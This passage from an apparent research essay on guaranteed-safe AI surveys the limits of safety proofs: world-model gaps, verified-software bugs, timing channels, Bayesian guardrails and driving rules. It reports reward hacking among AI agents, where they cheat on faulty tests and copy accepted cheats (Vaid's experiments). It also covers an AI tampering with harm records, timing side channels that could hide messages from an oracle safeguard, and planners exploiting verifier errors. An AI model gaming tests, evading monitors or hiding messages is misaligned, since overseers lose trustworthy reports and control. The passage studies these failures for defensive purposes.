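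| Limit on dangerous actions accepted | Guaranteed chance of accepting none in 60 steps | Safe actions refused, 192-number state | Safe actions refused, 20-number state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Almost 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 2% | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 89% | 67% | 28% |

The guarantee is vacuous at the loosest limit. At the tightest limit, the first filter rejects two thirds of the safe actions, and the guarantee still allows an 11% chance of accepting a dangerous one.

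Mootz and colleagues ran a planner with each of the 2% filters. With the filter that used the 192-number state, the ball reached 39% of the reachable goals, compared with 72% for the planner alone. With the filter that used the 20-number state, the ball also reached 72%, and collisions fell from 48% of runs to 7%. A good abstraction can evidently improve both safety and usefulness, although training this one required thousands of examples that a simulator had labelled safe or dangerous.

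Average error rates can also hide the failures that matter most. The filter with the 192-number state accepted about 2% of all dangerous actions, as intended, but 15% of those where the block was the danger. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish a world model's safety.

### Sets that grow until nothing passes

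Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people by a set of possible behaviours. This approach needs no error rate if the set includes everything that could happen, but such sets tend to grow as verification covers a longer period.

Suppose a warehouse vehicle has to stay within half a metre of its planned path. Each step adds up to 1 millimetre of new position error, and existing errors grow by 10% because the vehicle tends to veer off course. After 42 steps the possible error exceeds half a metre, so the verifier can't certify a journey of that length or longer. If the proof includes a steering controller that shrinks existing errors by 10% a step, the error never exceeds 1 centimetre, however long the journey. Feedback therefore restores a useful guarantee without changing the model or the error added at each step.

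Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, apply this idea to learned world models. Their method plans a path and a feedback controller together, and requires every latent state the robot might reach to pass a learned safety test. They report that the method is safer and reaches more goals than earlier methods on tasks that include handling a rope.

They size their error set using conformal prediction and divide the allowed failure probability equally among the steps. For a 5% chance of failure over 20 steps, the error set is finite only if they have at least 399 calibration examples. For a 1 in 10,000 chance over 1,000 steps, they would need about 10 million. With fewer examples, the method sets the error bound to infinity, and no plan can pass. This is less misleading than a small bound that the data don't support. Even with enough examples, the guarantee assumes that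 errors during operation resemble those in the calibration data.

A shorter horizon also keeps a set small. If a delivery robot's model allows a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 2 metres a second, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 10 metres after five seconds. A robot that had to prove each five-second plan safe could hardly move in a busy corridor. If the robot can stop in half a second, and standing still counts as safe, it needs to consider only the next half-second, in which the pedestrian can cover at most 1 metre. It can repeat the proof before every move.

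The result still depends on the assumed speed, and 2 metres a second will sometimes be too low because some pedestrians run. A limit of 10 metres a second would cover almost anyone, but the robot would have to stop whenever a person came within 5 metres plus its own braking distance. That might cause little delay in an empty warehouse, but it might prevent the robot from making any deliveries in a hospital corridor.

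## Looking for effects the model has no variable for

A pedestrian who runs at 4 metres a second breaks the assumption behind the delivery robot's proof, but the designer can cover that case by raising the assumed speed. Spilled oil is harder to cover because the model has no variable for the state of the floor. If the robot needs two seconds to stop on an oily floor instead of half a second, its safety proof no longer applies, whatever pedestrian speed the designer assumed. A higher assumed speed would make the robot brake earlier and might prevent a collision by luck, but the designer couldn't use the model to work out how much higher it should be.

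An error bound can cover some effects that the model has no variable for. The positioning device's nominal model included no delay, but the bound W still covered delays of up to 0.1 seconds, because a delay only changes how one modelled signal responds to another.

Widening the error bounds may not help when the model omits a cause that links quantities it treats as independent. Suppose a grid model gives each of two power lines at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day and treats the failures as independent. The chance that both fail is then at most one in a million. An engineer widens both bounds tenfold, which raises that limit to 1 in 10,000. But wildfire smoke, which the model leaves out, disables both lines on one day in 500. Each line's failure rate is still within its widened bound, yet the two fail together 20 times as often as the new limit allows. The engineer could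 cover the smoke without modelling it by dropping the independence assumption, but the limit on both lines failing would then rise to 1 in 100.

An effect can also fall on something the model doesn't describe. If the positioning device's motor overheats an instrument next to it, no value of W will make the stability proof cover the instrument. Somebody has to add the instrument's temperature to the model and a limit on it to the specification.

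The ball-and-maze simulation by Mootz and colleagues had a similar gap. The world model's latent state no longer represented the block, and making the threshold stricter could not restore that information.

### Robust yet fragile designs

Optimizing a system against expected disturbances can make it more sensitive to unexpected ones, a pattern often called "robust yet fragile". Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* demonstrates this with a toy model of a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. A spark lands on a random square and burns every tree connected to it. An algorithm plants trees one at a time, putting each where it most increases the number of trees expected to survive a fire, given where sparks usually land.

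The result is a dense forest in which more than 90% of the squares still hold trees after an average spark. Firebreaks are close together where sparks are common, with large unbroken patches of trees where sparks are rare. A single tree in a firebreak can let fire cross it, whereas small changes make little difference to a randomly planted forest. If sparks begin to land evenly, large fires become more common than small ones.

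A smaller example shows the size of the effect. A forester has 100 hectares and enough money to divide them into 11 patches. Half of the forest gets 99% of the sparks, and each spark burns one patch.

| Layout | Average loss, sparks as forecast | Average loss, sparks spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 patches in the busy half, 1 in the quiet half | 5.5 hectares | 27.5 hectares |
| 8 patches in the busy half, 3 in the quiet half | 6.4 hectares | 11.5 hectares |
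| 11 equal patches | 9.1 hectares | 9.1 hectares |

The first layout is the best possible if the forecast is right, but the worst of the three if it is wrong. Compared with the first, the second layout loses less than one extra hectare if the forecast is right and saves 16 hectares if the sparks move.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, found that such insurance can require only a small loss of yield. They designed forests for a risk-averse owner, who minds one huge fire more than many small ones that together burn as many trees. On a 128-by-128 grid, designing for strong risk aversion eliminated the risk of losing the whole forest and reduced the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.888. They also conjectured that the design would cope better with faulty firebreaks and changes in the sparks.

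Optimized systems also differ in how fragile they become. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) divided the forest among many owners who each optimized their own part, and found intermediate cases that resisted the expected fires and were "not very fragile to changes". But *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports that networks with linear dynamics can't have both the best possible robustness and the best possible performance.

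An AI planner that searches for the most productive plan a verifier will accept is in the same position as the forester. The search avoids harms that appear in the world model but can't account for those the model has no variable for. A developer can respond as Newman and colleagues did, by accepting a somewhat less productive plan, but this only helps if the margin this leaves happens to cover the missing effect.

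### What went wrong around verified software

Verified software offers unusually good evidence about what models omit, because researchers can inspect both the program and its proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that coordinate data across several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, feeding the systems faulty network and disk behaviour, and checking whether bugs known from one system also occurred in the others.

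| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar's servers applied duplicate messages again, so an old value could overwrite a newer one |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, IronFleet's tools could approve incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
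| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its programmers sent updates between servers by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A single lost message could permanently hide an update, and later updates that depended on it, from a server's users. The proof remained valid because it did not cover lost messages.

The table shows no protocol bugs, although Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for them during a study of more than eight months. Such bugs are common even in mature unverified systems, so verification evidently removed the errors it covered. The remaining bugs were mostly in a few hundred lines of code at the edge of the verified part, so an auditor with limited time should begin there. However, three research prototypes are a small sample, and the search concentrated on source code, so it may have missed problems elsewhere. Fonseca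 and colleagues also built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it knowing about those bugs, so that figure doesn't predict how many new ones it would catch.

In 2026, Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, described bugs in production programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Raft has a formal specification, but nobody had verified these programs against it. The company argues that such code is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions, and that formal specifications are rarely complete.

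### The kernel proof that left out time

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. Its developers have proved that the code meets its specification, and have also proved that programs can't read each other's secrets except where the system's owner allows it. They list what they take for granted in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The secrecy proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The developers add: "We know this not to be the case."

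The main omission is timing. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A spy program can fill the cache with its own data, wait while another program runs, and then time how long its own data take to read back. Slow reads reveal which parts of the cache the other program used. If the parts used depend on a secret key, the spy learns something about the key. The spy breaks no rule about memory, because it reads only its own data. A proof could cover every possible content of every memory cell and still miss this leak, because the information is in the timing.

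*Time Protection* (2018) reports that attackers had already extracted encryption keys by such means, and that timing channels had no comprehensive solution. In January of that year, researchers had disclosed Spectre, an attack on a feature that lets processors guess which instructions come next and run them early. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but traces stay in the cache. An attacker can induce a program to read secret data during a wrong guess, and then recover the data by timing memory accesses.

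seL4's developers have since built mechanisms to close these channels, but bringing them into the proof has taken years. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, works on one of the missing steps. The existing proof relates the kernel's C code to a simpler program with the same behaviour. Two programs can behave identically and still touch different memory addresses, which is harmless for the original proof but matters for the cache.

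A safeguard proposed in Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* has the same gap. It accepts an AI system's solution only if the solution comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The system can then only give that solution or decline, so its answer conveys at most one bit and can't hide a message. A commenter pointed out that the system's response time or energy use could also carry information. If it can answer in any of 1,024 one-second slots, its choice of slot conveys another 10 bits. Releasing all answers at a fixed time would close the timing channel, but the designers would first have to think of it.

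### A bound that needs the truth on the list

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that doesn't require knowing which theory of the world is true. The guardrail rejects an AI agent's proposed action if any sufficiently credible theory gives the action too high a probability of harm.

The guardrail starts with a list of theories, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then ranks the theories by weight. A theory stays in the credible set if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The main theorem has one condition:

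α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory).

If that holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the credible set.

The proof uses the fact that, when the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's weight does not rise on average. A positive quantity with that property has at most a chance δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, and that product is greater than α. In that case, the true theory always stays in the credible set, because the combined weight of the theories can't exceed 1. The highest estimate in the set is then at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

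If the true theory has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and the developer accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, α has to be below 1 in 20,000. The guardrail can then still block an action because of a theory that the data have almost ruled out. With a prior weight of one in a million, α has to be below 1 in 20 million, and the guardrail has to account for even less likely theories. If the true theory isn't on the list, its weight is zero and no value of α meets the condition. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the developer has to assume a minimum for its prior weight, which serves the same purpose as an error bound.

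Bengio and colleagues also prove that, for independent data and after enough observations, the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm doesn't underestimate the harm. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes. If the true theory is missing from the list, the weight moves to the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy.

Those theories can be badly wrong about harm. Suppose a medicine injures half of the patients who also take a second drug and nobody else, and 1% of patients take both. No theory on the list has a variable for the second drug, so each assigns all patients the same risk. As data accumulate, the weight settles on theories with a risk of about 0.5%. For a patient taking both drugs, the true risk is 50%, which is 100 times higher. Using the most cautious theory in the credible set doesn't help much, because the remaining theories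 assign nearly the same risk, and more data of the same kind only bring their estimates closer together.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and an unknown subset of the features determines the average payout. Each of the 1,024 possible subsets is a theory, and all theories have equal prior weight. A payout above a threshold makes the machine explode and ends the game, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. Each game allows up to 25 plays, and Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each setting.

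With α near zero, few games ended in an explosion, but the guardrail rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it performed roughly as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' predictions. A 95% guarantee would require α below about 1 in 20,000 here, which is at the cautious end of the range.

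The true theory was always among the 1,024, so the experiment measured how much was lost by being cautious but didn't test what happens when the true theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues list the need for a complete true theory among their open problems. They suggest working with partial explanations instead, as people do when they imagine how a plan might go wrong without a full theory of the world.

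They also consider a subtler omission, the difference between harm and recorded harm. Theories about each make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so the data can't separate them. If an AI system tampers with the records, the new data favour the wrong theory. Until then, a small enough α keeps both theories in the credible set, provided that someone has put both on the list. The guardrail can then reject the first act of tampering if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

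### What sets of distributions relax

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, doesn't require any hypothesis to describe the world exactly. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) analyses a version in which a model M maps each action a to a set M(a) of probability distributions over what the agent might observe next. The actual distribution can be a different member of the set each time, and can even depend on what the agent did earlier. A household robot's model could describe furniture with precise probabilities and people only with wide sets of distributions.

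A model of the medicine could allow each patient's risk to be anything from 0 to 60%. That range includes every patient's true risk, even though the model has no variable for the second drug. A planner using this model has to assume that any patient's risk might be 60%, so it would probably withhold the medicine even from the 99% who could take it safely.

The guarantee concerns regret, the gap between what the agent earns and a benchmark. Here the benchmark is the best average reward an agent could secure if it knew M and the environment always made the worst choice M allows. For one class of repeated tasks, Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so with a hundred times as many attempts, the average regret per attempt falls about tenfold. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

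This theory still assumes realizability, but in a much weaker form: at least one model on the list must have sets that contain the true distribution at every step. A designer can always satisfy this by adding a model that allows anything to happen after any action, but the benchmark for that model is the worst possible outcome, so the guarantee it adds is vacuous. Appel and Kosoy also assume a known reward that depends only on the agent's actions and observations, so damage that never shows up in an observation doesn't lower the reward. Finally, a regret bound permits losses while the agent learns, which is acceptable for a delivery service but not when the first loss is a catastrophe.

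*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists infra-Bayesian probabilities among the ways to build a world model that returns sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. The agent represents each hypothesis by a finite set of formulas for expected reward and picks the action whose worst value is highest. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard learning agents. It handles only problems with a few outcomes and no changing state, and the researchers chose the sets of possibilities themselves.

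### Restricting where the system operates

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, has argued that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require a system to measure its own ignorance perfectly, which is impossible. This is true of unconditional safety, as the medicine example shows. The remaining theories agreed as closely about the patients taking both drugs as about everyone else, but were badly wrong about those patients. As Ammann points out in the soundness reply, a conditional guarantee is still possible if somebody can defend its premise. They could do that by making the world less open, or by using a model loose enough to include what its designers don't know.

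In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) describes how safety engineers already begin by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Dietterich adds that designers must detect departures from this domain during operation and should treat the design as never finished.

seL4's developers restrict the domain too. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor's protections, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The developers didn't model all such devices. They require users either to leave them out or to verify the software that drives them.

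A list of permitted conditions protects against more surprises than a list of forbidden ones, but it leaves a robot fewer places to work. A delivery robot that may operate anywhere except in rain or on ice can still drive onto spilled oil. Restricting it to dry floors that someone has just inspected rules out oil even if the designer never thought of it, as long as the inspector notices it. No comparable list exists for an AI agent with open access to the internet, and writing one would mean taking most of that access away.

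### Can a check on protein pairs rule out infection?

A dispute about DNA synthesis tests the looser-model approach. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and a proof would have to include quantum chemistry. Like Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds also objected that a proof relative to a world model doesn't justify the model itself, and would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

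Ammann later argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a checker could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole body. It could model how each protein encoded by the virus's genes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, using a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no viral protein can help the virus enter a cell, the virus is harmless. Because the check is an overapproximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

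This answers part of the objection, since the check doesn't depend on what unknown RNA does inside the body. But the check is sound only if every route into a cell involves a pair of proteins that the checker examines. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the cell surface, so a model that left out sugars could approve influenza. HIV normally needs two human surface proteins to enter a cell, so a checker that only tested whether either one was sufficient alone could approve HIV. Biologists know about both routes and could add them to the model, but the proof would still succeed if the model lacked a route that nobody has discovered.

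Making the check more cautious soon makes it unusable. Ammann acknowledges that flagging every sequence whose proteins bind to human surface proteins would also catch many useful drugs. Suppose a sequence encodes ten proteins and the checker compares each with 3,000 human ones, or 30,000 pairs in total. If it raises a false alarm for one pair in 1,000, a harmless sequence will trigger about 30 alarms, and almost nothing will pass. To pass nine out of ten harmless sequences, the checker needs a false-alarm rate below about one pair in 285,000, if the errors are independent, and it must still catch every dangerous pair.

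Ammann offers the scheme as an illustration and says it is beyond current capabilities. In the fuller version, laboratories would develop antibodies against the flagged proteins, and machines would block only sequences for which no antibody worked. That would let through more of the useful sequences, but safety would also depend on the antibodies working in patients and reaching them in time. Laboratories would have no antibody ready for a dangerous protein that the check had failed to flag.

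Omohundro, replying to Hatfield-Dodds in a comment on Ammann's post, said that the original proposal never involved predicting which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it makes nothing else. This restricts the machine's operating domain and makes verification much easier, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. The board would still need biology to decide what goes on the list, and would have to consider whether customers could join approved fragments into something dangerous. Researchers developing a new vaccine would often need a sequence that isn't on the list, and would have to wait for the board to approve it.

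## Allowing for people and AI systems that respond to the model

Unlike springs or power lines, people and AI systems can respond to a safety measure. For example, a customer might get around the board's list by joining approved DNA fragments into something dangerous. A worst-case guarantee covers even an opponent, provided the opponent stays inside the uncertainty set. The positioning device is stable for every delay of up to 0.1 seconds, whether the delay arises by chance or is chosen by a saboteur who has studied the controller. A saboteur who could keep changing the delay would gain little, because this loop stays stable as long as a varying delay never exceeds 0.1875 seconds, compared with 0.196 seconds for a fixed delay.

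The guarantee fails when an opponent can act outside the set, or when the controller itself gives people a reason to do so.

### A safe gap between two cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules for automated cars, with a proof that a car following them will not cause a crash as long as other road users keep within stated limits. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) rule out the stronger guarantee that the car will never be in a crash. A car surrounded by traffic can do nothing if the cars around it steer into it, and it could avoid being surrounded only by staying off the road.

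For two cars travelling in one lane at the same speed v, the smallest safe gap is

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − v²/2B.

Here ρ is the follower's response time, a is the most it accelerates during that time, b is the least it brakes afterwards, and B is the hardest the leader brakes. The first three terms add up to the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last is the distance the leader covers while stopping.

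Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres a second (108 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at no more than 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The follower needs up to 139 metres to stop and the leader at least 56, so the safe gap is about 83 metres.

The proof works by induction. The follower starts at a safe distance. If the gap shrinks to the minimum, the follower must respond within half a second and brake until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. The formula ensures that it can't hit the leader in the meantime, and afterwards the same argument applies. The proof doesn't depend on the leader's motives, so even a malicious driver in front who brakes at the worst possible moment can't cause a collision without braking harder than 8 m/s² or reversing.

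A leader that can brake at 10 m/s² stops in 45 metres, which raises the safe gap to about 94 metres. If the follower is only 83 metres behind and brakes no harder than the rule requires, it hits the leader at 34 km/h. If the follower brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 4, it stops in time. As with the positioning device, the guarantee is lost when the premise fails, but an accident isn't certain.

A following car cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) list factors that can improve braking, including new tyres, low tyre pressure and the strength of the driver's leg. Most cars aren't designed to brake at more than about 10 m/s², but some on public roads probably can. Koopman and colleagues warn that choosing a "worst" value that is only probably right "simply buries the problem".

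### Who sets the limits on other drivers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. The closest thing to a common rule is IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard that requires developers to make assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. When one car follows another, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for the car in front, but the standard doesn't give a number for it.

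The overview mentions a German regulation that lets developers assume at most 10 m/s². For people crossing illegally at junctions, it lists one source with a top speed of 4.6 metres a second and another with 12.4, which is about as fast as an Olympic sprinter. A developer could cite either figure. IEEE has since published guidance on choosing and validating the numbers. The working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, warns that complying with the guidance doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system, and gives a similar warning about the standard.

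Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to estimate limits on road users' behavior from drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen. They took the largest value seen in almost three hours as each limit. For a car with another car behind it, the hardest braking was 2.0 m/s².

Using that number in the RSS formula would be dangerous. At the campus speed limit of 50 km/h, with the follower's figures from the earlier example, the formula gives a safe gap of 25 metres if the leader's braking limit is 8 m/s², but zero if it is 2 m/s². The formula is partly at fault, because Koopman and colleagues found that it can miss collisions when the follower has better brakes than the leader. Their corrected version gives a gap of about 2 metres, but a follower that close would hit a leader braking at 8 m/s² in well under a second.

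A maximum taken from a short recording depends heavily on where the recording was made and how long it lasted. Elli (2021), in *AV Safety Metrics*, analysed three hours of Los Angeles freeway traffic involving more than 30,000 vehicles. Braking of at least 4 m/s², twice the campus maximum, occurred in 0.15% of the car-following cases.

Longer recordings are of limited help because sensor errors can look like violent driving. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, counted how many road users accelerated or braked at more than 6 m/s² in four large collections of driving data. The share ranged from zero in a collection filmed by drones to almost 12% in one recorded by sensors on cars. Another collection recorded from cars included speeds of nearly 100 metres a second. Much of the difference in shares is probably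 sensor error, so these data can't establish how often road users would exceed a limit of 6 m/s².

Drivers also break rules they know. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, checked recordings from six American cities against the advice to stay three seconds behind the car in front. Just over half of the drivers always did so, a figure that includes drivers with nobody close ahead of them. Large breaches were rare. An automated car that keeps its own distance perfectly may therefore have somebody too close behind it. If it brakes hard and the driver behind hits it, then under RSS that driver is to blame, so the guarantee holds even though the passengers have been in a crash.

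### When a policy changes the behaviour it relies on

A limit that accurately describes today's drivers may become inaccurate once automated cars are common, because people who are used to these cars may drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues give this possible change in behavior as a reason to distrust road tests.

This is the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a model fitted to behaviour under one policy can't be trusted to predict behaviour under another. In American data from the 1960s, unemployment was low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once people expected higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that don't change with policy,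 such as people's preferences and the available technology.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives a general mathematical treatment in which the data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the deployed model θ. A developer who deploys a model and keeps refitting it to the new data may or may not reach a point where refitting no longer changes the model.

A car company could face this problem when setting B, the limit on the leader's braking. Suppose the hardest braking is 4 m/s² before automated cars arrive, but drivers then learn that the cars behind them leave room for sudden stops, and start to brake later and harder. Suppose also that the hardest braking rises by 0.5 m/s² for every 1 m/s² the company includes in B.

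| Version of the car | Limit, from the latest data | Hardest braking once the cars are on the road |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 6 |
| Second | 6 | 7 |
| Third | 7 | 7.5 |
| Fourth | 7.5 | 7.75 |

Every limit in the table was correct for the data used to set it but too low for the traffic that followed. The limit and the hardest braking both approach 8 m/s², and a company that knew how drivers would respond could have set the limit there from the start. If drivers matched each increase in full, the hardest braking would stay 4 m/s² above the limit, and refitting wouldn't catch up until tyre grip kept drivers from braking any harder.

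Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting settles on one model if the data shift little enough with each change in the model, given certain conditions on how the developer measures error. In the car example, the data must shift by less than 1 m/s² for each 1 m/s² added to the limit. Somebody also has to bound this sensitivity in advance, and data from before deployment contain almost no information about it. The final model fits the behaviour it brings about, but it isn't necessarily the best model.

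Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar argument against validating cars by simulation. Suppose a simulator predicts one car's accident rate to within one in a billion per hour. The developer then changes the software, and with a probability of one in 100 million the new version makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. A simulator that doesn't model this confusion could still be accurate for the old software, but its error for the new version would be ten times what the developer thought possible. Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because cases from before and after such a change aren't exchangeable.

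### Why a planner seeks out the errors in its model

A planner can make its model's predictions less accurate even if nobody reacts to it. When it compares many plans and chooses the one with the best predicted result, it tends to choose a plan whose result the model overestimates.

Suppose an AI system searches a million schedules for a power grid, and the specification allows a blackout risk of 10 in 100,000. Every schedule has a true risk of 12 in 100,000, but the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 in 100,000. A schedule picked at random would pass about 2% of the time. The most favourable of a million errors averages about 4.9 standard deviations, so the best-looking schedule has an estimated risk of about 7.1 in 100,000 and passes easily. The most favourable error would average 2.5 standard deviations with 100 schedules and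 about 6 with a billion, so a more powerful search makes the chosen schedule's estimate less reliable.

Real plans differ in quality, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the true risks varied as much as the errors do, half of the top-rated plan's apparent advantage would be real, but the model would still overrate the plan by about 3.4 standard deviations.

A developer who checked the model on randomly chosen schedules would find nothing wrong, because the errors would average zero with the expected spread. But a bound on the average error fails when the planner searches for schedules that pass instead of choosing at random. A uniform bound covers every schedule, so it still holds for whichever one the planner finds. If an engineer has shown that no estimate is ever wrong by more than 3, the verifier can add 3 to each estimate and accept only schedules with an estimate of 7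 or less. When every true risk is 12, no estimate can be below 9, so nothing passes however many schedules the planner tries.

If errors are normally distributed, a fairly small increase in the margin turns an average bound into a nearly uniform one. A margin of 2.3 standard deviations gives 99% confidence for a single schedule, and 5.6 gives the same confidence for all million together. The normal assumption is weakest for rare, large errors. If the model is badly wrong about one plan in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random plans has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while a search through a million plans will encounter about 100 of those errors.

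The developer could also re-estimate the winner's risk with a second model. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate for the winning schedule will be close to 12, and the schedule will almost certainly fail. Two networks trained on the same data may not be independent enough, as the slippery patch in Cao and Bansal's car simulation showed.

Specifications that rely on a stand-in for harm have the same weakness, described by Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it constrains plans well.

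### Opponents that search and agents that copy

An opponent can also do the searching. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, which played the board game Go better than any human. These programs won by exploiting KataGo's mistakes rather than by playing well. The most successful one steered the game towards large circular groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged, and won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version.

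KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. A 2024 follow-up study tested that defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

These results are out of date for Go programs, but they separate two sources of error that are usually mixed. The rules of Go are completely known, so KataGo had a perfect model of what each move does to the board. Its mistakes came from a learned judgement of who was winning. That judgement was excellent on average, but the attackers only needed to find positions where it was wrong.

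AI agents can also change one another's behaviour without any of them looking for a weakness. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a particular test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task honestly.

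Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A safety case built on the first figure, 7%, could be wrong by a factor of more than ten. If 16 agents each cheated independently at that rate, about one of them would cheat on average. But there is a 69% chance that at least one cheats, and if the other 15 then see that cheat marked as accepted, about 14 of them will cheat too, at a rate of 94%.

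Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that next saw them in the record cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater per network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than afterwards. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

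The size of the effect depends on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the other agents ran on a single OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

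Evidence from real use is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board, but notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged behaviour that had begun without it. A developer would have to test agents in the groups they will work in, with records like the ones they will see. Even those results may not carry over to ordinary use, because models often recognise that they are being tested.

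### Describing people by what they could do

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can answer much of this by saying that their world models describe each person with a set of possible behaviours rather than a single prediction. If the set includes the ways people might respond to a new policy, a change in their behaviour doesn't invalidate the proof, and the Lucas critique loses its force.

RSS follows this approach. An automated car can work out the response RSS requires to each nearby vehicle separately and then follow the strictest one, so its designers don't need a model of how drivers influence one another.

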